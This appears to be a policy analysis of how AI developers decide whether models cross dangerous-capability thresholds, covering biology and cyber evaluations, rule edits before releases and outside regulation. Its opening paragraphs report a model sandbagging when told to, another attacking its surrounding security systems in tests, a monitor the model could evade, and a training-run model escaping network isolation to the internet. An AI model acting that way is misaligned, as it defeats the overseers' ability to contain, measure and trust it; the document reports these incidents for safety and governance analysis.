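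Astra hid its underperformance only when told to, and OpenAI relied on other evidence that the model was unlikely to misbehave. In one test of very difficult tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but on 9 September OpenAI (2026) added a warning to the card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. A published standard would let readers check whether good behaviour in tests was enough to make up for a monitor that the model could evade.

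On 20 September, a model in training got around OpenAI's network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The halt was broader than the selective restrictions on Astra in August, and OpenAI imposed it without a new threshold determination because its protections had failed.

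The incident shows that OpenAI's development safeguards still had a serious gap less than three weeks after the company found that a model was Critical. It happened in a research environment, so it is not evidence that the safeguards on the released model were inadequate. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order.

### What became of provisional labels

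Astra's cybersecurity designation is the clearest case of a developer resolving its doubt, and the result was a higher level of concern. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November, it also rated that model Critical, up from High for its predecessor, CNA reported.

The doubt about biology has lasted much longer. In September 2026, almost 14 months after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI concluded in Astra's card that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High" and that laboratory studies might still change this. But in its summary of the card, OpenAI said it had "determined" that Astra reaches High in biology and chemistry. Someone who read only the summary would think the question was settled.

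OpenAI based the biological designation on four tests. Astra refused many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated scores that counted every refusal as a correct answer:

| Biology test | Trigger score | Astra's score | Score counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Faulty published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
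| Faulty unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded the trigger score on three of the four tests, but on the tacit knowledge test it did so only with the adjustment for refusals, which added the equivalent of 16 correct answers out of 60. The adjustment is sensible under the rule-out standard because it gives the highest score the model might have achieved without refusing. It would be a poor way to prove a crossing, because the model might have answered some of the refused questions wrongly.

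OpenAI also thinks that the tacit knowledge test and the test with unpublished protocols may be saturated. If those two are excluded, Astra scores above the trigger on one remaining test and below the trigger on the other. These results justify continued caution but don't settle whether Astra can help a novice make a weapon.

OpenAI also checked whether Astra might need the Critical safeguards in biology. Astra scored below the trigger on each of four tests of biological design, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. It called three of the trigger scores difficult to set and its approach to all four preliminary. A developer that wants to rule out a crossing should leave a wide margin below trigger scores this uncertain. Astra's margin was fairly wide on a test of which bat coronaviruses could enter cells (0.45 against a trigger of 0.75) but narrower on a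 test of viral packaging (0.53 against 0.60).

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, and it does not appear to have published a final determination of whether the model needed them. When Anthropic replaced the policy behind the precautionary decision, it promised to keep the protections, so they stayed in place without Anthropic having to settle the question.

No developer seems to have publicly withdrawn a precautionary designation after finding that a model was below the threshold. This is weak evidence about whether the designations were correct, because a developer that never completes the necessary study has no grounds to withdraw one.

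The novice laboratory trial described earlier gives an idea of how large such a study might need to be. With 153 participants, its estimate for a typical task was 1.42 times, with an upper bound of 2.62. Suppose again that the threshold is a doubling, and that a larger trial would produce the same estimate. For the upper bound to fall below 2, the gap between it and the estimate would have to shrink by a factor of about 1.8 on a logarithmic scale. Because the width of the interval falls with the square root of the number of participants, the trial would need about 3.2 times as many people, or roughly 490.

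## Whether developers choose the standard that costs them least

In June 2026 Anthropic used both standards of proof in its system card for Claude Mythos 5. For CB-1, the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic wrote that it would classify the model as having crossed it "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". For CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, it concluded that the model had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

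Anthropic had been using the CB-1 safeguards for a year, but it had not promised to achieve on its own the stronger security it recommends for CB-2. Differences like this one raise the suspicion that developers may act on doubt when the safeguards are ready and cheap, but ask for evidence of a crossing when the next level would require a halt or defences they cannot build.

### The main determinations of 2025 and 2026

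The companies do not name the standard they use, so the "Standard" column in this table is an interpretation of how they decided.

| Model and ability | Wording | Standard | What a crossing required | Safeguards ready? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), known weapons | "not yet determined" | Rule-out | ASL-3 | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, help to state weapons programmes | Ruled out | Rule-out, on thin evidence | ASL-4 | No, Anthropic had not specified them |
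| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent (July 2025), biology | No "definitive evidence" | Rule-out | High safeguards | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026), cybersecurity | "treating as" High | Rule-out | High safeguards | Disputed for misalignment |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), AI research | "more tenuous than for any previous model" | Rule-out on paper, looser in practice | ASL-3 security, a written case on misalignment, a check for the next threshold | Mostly |
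| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), known weapons | "difficult to say with full confidence" | Rule-out | ASL-3 | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5, novel weapons | "does not cross" | Evidence of crossing | ASL-3 protections for more uses, advice to policymakers | Partly |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5, AI research | No "sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration" | Evidence of crossing | Security and monitoring projects, outside review | Under way |
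| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 (July 2026), AI self-improvement | None "reach" High | Unclear | High safeguards | Largely, because of biology and cybersecurity |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (August 2026), cybersecurity | Could not "rule out" Critical | Rule-out | A halt until OpenAI had specified Critical safeguards | Not fully |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon (September 2026), cybersecurity and biology | "cannot rule out" that it is approaching critical levels | Close to rule-out | Mitigations | Yes |

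Six rows in the table fit the suspicion that developers choose the standard that burdens them least. Four of these are simple cases in which the company acted because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and already had the safeguards ready. They are Claude Opus 4 and Mythos 5 on known weapons, ChatGPT agent, and Argon.

Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4 could help state weapons programmes also fits the idea that developers choose the least burdensome standard. Anthropic's policy required the same proof that the model lacked the capability, but the company tested for this one more lightly. In the version then in force, Anthropic wrote only that it expected the threshold to require ASL-4 and planned to explain later what that would involve. It had also promised to describe the safeguards before deploying any model that reached the threshold, so a finding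 that Claude Opus 4 had reached it would have blocked the release.

GPT-5.3-Codex fits because OpenAI acted on doubt about cybersecurity but not about long-range autonomy, where a crossing would have required the disputed misalignment safeguards.

Four rows don't fit well with the suspicion that developers choose the least burdensome standard, because the company found no crossing even though one would have added few requirements. GPT-5.6 already needed High security for its other abilities. Claude Opus 4.6 already met most of the requirements, but the suspicion can partly explain that case, since a crossing would also have obliged Anthropic to show that the model had not reached the next threshold.

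Mythos 5 is also a weak example of a developer choosing the least burdensome standard on novel weapons. Anthropic released it to the public as Claude Fable 5, with new filters that block frontier biology research requests and pass them to an older model. It planned to give vetted users access to the full biological abilities. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promises to maintain at least ASL-3 protections for both weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do. The company therefore did much of what a crossing would have required, but it avoided having to admit that it was over a threshold without meeting its own recommendation to the industry.

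OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra contradicts the suspicion that developers choose whichever standard burdens them least. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached its highest capability level, even though its framework called for a halt at that level and it had published no standard for the safeguards. It later declared a crossing as well. The announcement added less burden than it might have, because the Hugging Face break-in had already forced OpenAI to tighten security and saying "cannot rule out" did not trigger the full halt. But OpenAI could have cited Irregular's less alarming results to support a conclusion that burdened it even less.

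Anthropic also withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, although no threshold appears to have required it. That decision is hard to explain by cost alone.

### Innocent explanations

Readiness and caution can be correlated without either causing the other. A company builds safeguards for the thresholds it expects its models to reach soon, so the safeguards tend to be ready where a crossing is most likely. Anthropic prepared its ASL-3 protections ahead of Claude Opus 4 because it expected its models to reach that threshold soon.

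A company that weighs costs honestly may follow the same pattern as a self-interested one, because the cost-ratio rule justifies requiring more evidence for costlier safeguards. Suppose the harm averted is 50. If the filters already exist and applying them needlessly costs 1, the cut-off is a probability of about 2%. If the next level needs a new security system that costs 25, the cut-off is 33%. At a 13% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, the company should switch on the filters but not build the security system.

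Both explanations predict the pattern, so it is weak evidence for one over the other. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a row would fit the pattern 90% of the time under self-interest and 80% of the time under honest weighing. Six fitting rows would then favour self-interest by (0.9/0.8)^6, or about 2 to 1, even if all six were independent. A contrary row such as Astra would have a 10% chance under self-interest and a 20% chance under honest weighing, so it would halve the ratio and leave the two explanations about equally supported. The four poor fits would count further against self-interest.

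Honestly weighing cost against risk can justify leaving out an expensive safeguard, but it can't justify saying that the model is below the threshold, because the probability of a crossing doesn't depend on what the safeguards cost. A company that estimates this probability at 13% and finds the safeguards too expensive should report the 13% and explain the cost.

The cut-off also has to reflect the harm to outsiders, and the greater harm at higher levels can offset the greater cost of the safeguards.

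### How to tell the explanations apart

A developer could fix its standard before testing by publishing the probability of a crossing at which it will apply each set of safeguards, with a rough account of the costs and harms behind each figure. If it weighs costs honestly, its decisions should follow those figures even when the results are inconvenient. Outsiders would have good reason to suspect self-interest if it revised a figure after seeing the results.

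Recording the estimate separately from the decision also helps. People who don't know what a crossing would cost the company could estimate the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, and management could then decide what to do. When safeguards become cheaper, an honest company may act on a lower probability, but its estimate for the same model should stay the same. If a company's estimates rise as soon as it can afford the safeguards, cost has been influencing those estimates.

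Karnofsky's account of the pressure he felt at Anthropic is some evidence that the burden a finding would impose on a developer can influence the finding, though he didn't think the pressure had led to unreasonable calls. His account is more direct evidence of motive than anything in the table, because he led the rewrite of the policy. Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold is weaker evidence, because its models had also improved a great deal since the rewrite.

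How a company treats inconvenient evidence can also indicate its motives. In the Claude Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic followed up only with the employees whose answers pointed towards a crossing. It could easily have questioned a few people from both sides, and a rule written beforehand requiring this would have removed the doubt about its motives.

### Changes to the rules near a release

A company can also change its rules instead of its finding. Anthropic did so shortly before two of the releases in the table.

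| | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model by insiders (14 May 2025, eight days before Claude Opus 4) | Covers "most insider risk", but not "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Covers "basic insider risk", but not "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Help with novel weapons (26 May 2026, two weeks before Mythos 5) | Can "significantly help threat actors" make and use them | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier |
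| Damage from novel weapons (same edit) | "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | "comparable to or worse than" COVID-19 |

The first edit changed a footnote to Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard. The old footnote excluded only a narrow group of insiders working for a state. The new one excludes all "sophisticated" insiders, which it defines as anyone inside the company who has standing access to systems that process the model's weights or can request temporary access. If a criminal gang bribed an engineer with ordinary access to those systems, the old standard would apparently have covered the theft, but the new one does not. The standard still covers theft by employees without such access.

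Anthropic called this a minor revision. It reasoned that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people getting an unprotected model, and that a universal attack on the filters is more likely to cause this than theft. At AI R&D-4, the feared harm was sabotage by the AI system inside the company, which does not depend on theft.

Critics disputed both reasons. They argued that someone might steal a valuable model for commercial gain and then let it spread, and that a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own research. They also pointed out that criminal hackers, whom the standard still covers, often get in by taking over an employee's account. Nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees had the relevant access. The critics suspected that the company had failed to meet the old standard and lowered it in time for the release.

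The edit concerned the safeguards rather than the model's abilities, so it did not change the threshold determination. It may have changed whether Anthropic could release Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. Under the old footnote, a company without the required insider controls would have needed interim measures giving the same level of assurance, such as storing the weights on an isolated network. Anthropic may have had such measures, or may have met the old standard in full, but it has not published enough for outsiders to tell. A precaution provides less assurance if the company can redefine it in the week before it takes effect.

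An earlier, less noticed edit mattered more for ASL-4. On 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It said that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels, so the commitment would add needless complexity. Less than eight weeks later, when it released its first model under ASL-3, it still had not specified the ASL-4 safeguards.

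#### The threshold for novel weapons

The May 2026 edit lowered the damage a weapon must be able to cause, which brings more weapons within the threshold, but raised the amount of help a model must give. Anthropic now asks whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do the whole job, from designing an agent to spreading it, when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A well-resourced team might have, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes. The baseline is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

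Anthropic said it changed the wording to track the feared scenario better. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the company described the change as a clarification, not a substantive revision. That description is hard to accept because a model can help an expert team a great deal without replacing the expert. Such a model could reach the threshold under one wording but not the other.

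Mythos 5 may be such a model. Anthropic found that it could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success", which seems to meet the old condition about significant help. But the model was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors. Anthropic therefore concluded that it could not replace most kinds of world-class expertise, though it added that such replacement "may now be possible in a few areas".

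The strongest sign that AI could replace specialist knowledge came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models and had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three were plant pathology specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI tools.

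If specialists and generalists were equally good at the task with the model, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. The result is therefore consistent with Anthropic's interpretation that the model had removed the specialists' advantage. But all six teams had the model, so the exercise does not show how large that advantage would have been without it. In a separate trial, five teams planned a biological catastrophe with the model's help, and every plan had critical gaps.

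In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz accepted that whether the model met the technical definition of CB-2 was a close call, but he thought it had probably crossed "the real CB-2", meaning the danger the threshold was meant to catch. If he is right, the new wording moved the official threshold away from that danger, which is the opposite of what Anthropic said the wording was for.

The edit probably did not change Anthropic's determination, though it made the determination easier to defend. Under the old wording, a company using the rule-out standard would have found it very difficult to clear Mythos 5. But Anthropic had already given up its rule-out rule in February, and a company that waited for evidence of a crossing could have cleared the model under either wording.

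#### Whether the timing is suspicious

An edit's closeness to a release is weaker evidence of a motive when releases are frequent. If a company releases a major model every six weeks, an edit on a random day has a one-in-three chance of falling in the two weeks before a release. Anthropic was releasing models faster than that in the spring of 2026, so the timing of the novel-weapons edit is weak evidence. The timing of the security edit is more suspicious, because it came in the last eight days before Claude Opus 4, after about three months without a major release. A random edit in that period would have had only about a 9% chance of falling in those eight days.

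Anthropic also made an edit with more mixed effects on 8 July 2026, when it revised its threshold for automated AI research. Suppose progress would have fallen from 10 points a year to 5 without AI, but AI kept it at 10. Anthropic says it would not count this as a crossing, even though AI doubled what the rate would otherwise have been, because the overall pace did not increase. This exclusion makes the threshold harder to reach.

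On the other hand, the July text lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed, and automation's role in the doubling need only be "plausible". Anthropic relied on such expectations when it declared the threshold met in November. A company that edited its rules only to avoid crossing thresholds would have had little reason to write the text that way.

OpenAI has not published a new version of its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, but it can change the effect of a rule by interpreting it. It did this in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, where it explained which safeguards the framework required. Publishing an interpretation alongside the release it permits raises the same doubt as editing the framework in the week before the release.

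### Whether an outside rule sets the standard of proof

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closest. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory to its safety and security chapter must define measurable tiers of risk, based at least partly on what a model can do, and explain how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. When it applies these criteria, it must leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including from poor elicitation, improvements to the model after testing, and safeguards that fail or attackers get around. It may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it must give the EU's AI Office its reasons and details of the margin.

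The Code puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the rule-out standard does. A signatory cannot go ahead merely because nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. But the burden applies to the risk that remains after safeguards, so a developer can release a model that has crossed a capability threshold if its safeguards are good enough.

The Code also leaves the size of the margin to the developer. Suppose two companies both set a tier at the point where a model doubles novices' success, and a study gives an upper bound of 1.7 times. A company with a 10% margin needs a bound below 1.8 and passes, while one with a 25% margin needs a bound below 1.5 and fails. Both could argue that their margin was appropriate under the Code.

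Developers also write the thresholds in their compliance documents. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, but it assessed Mythos 5 against the same definition of CB-2 under that framework and its voluntary policy. California's SB 53 holds companies to frameworks they write themselves. A regulator can check whether a company followed its definition, but has less basis for objecting if the definition is too narrow.

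Anthropic itself recommends a stricter system, with third parties deciding whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. It adds that countries should harmonise their rules, including their "standards of evidence", to avoid a race to the bottom. A third-party body could set one standard of proof for every company, so that developers no longer make the choice that raises the suspicion that they pick the least burdensome standard.

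### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

The frameworks that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published in 2025 do not appear to contain a general rule that the company must assume a model has crossed a threshold until it can show the model hasn't. Later versions may differ.

Meta's wording was the closest to the evidence-of-crossing standard. A model reached Meta's highest level, at which the company would stop development, if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. Read literally, this requires Meta to find both that the model makes the attack possible and that nothing else does. At the level below, Meta would withhold a model that gave significant uplift until it had reduced the risk. Meta thus required the most evidence where the consequence for the company was most severe, as one would expect whether it was acting in self-interest or weighing the consequences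 honestly.

Microsoft used two steps, much as Google does. It first ran broad tests for early signs of dangerous ability, which worked like an alert. It then took a closer look at models that showed these signs and rated each risk as low, medium, high or critical. It promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. Its framework did not specify which rating a model should get if the closer examination was inconclusive.

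Amazon promised not to deploy a model that exceeded one of its critical thresholds unless it had appropriate safeguards. For weapons, the threshold was help, beyond what other public tools offer, that would let a non-expert "reliably" produce and use a weapon. It is difficult to prove either way whether a non-expert could do this reliably, which makes Amazon's lack of a rule for uncertain cases especially important.

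xAI partly avoided the question by setting limits on how its models behave instead of on what they can do. It would accept the risk of deployment if a model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. This limit is precise, and xAI fixed it in advance, so the company has less room to choose a convenient standard afterwards. But a model can meet the limit by refusing, however dangerous its knowledge is. The result would tell xAI little about what someone could do with the model after stealing it or getting past the refusals.
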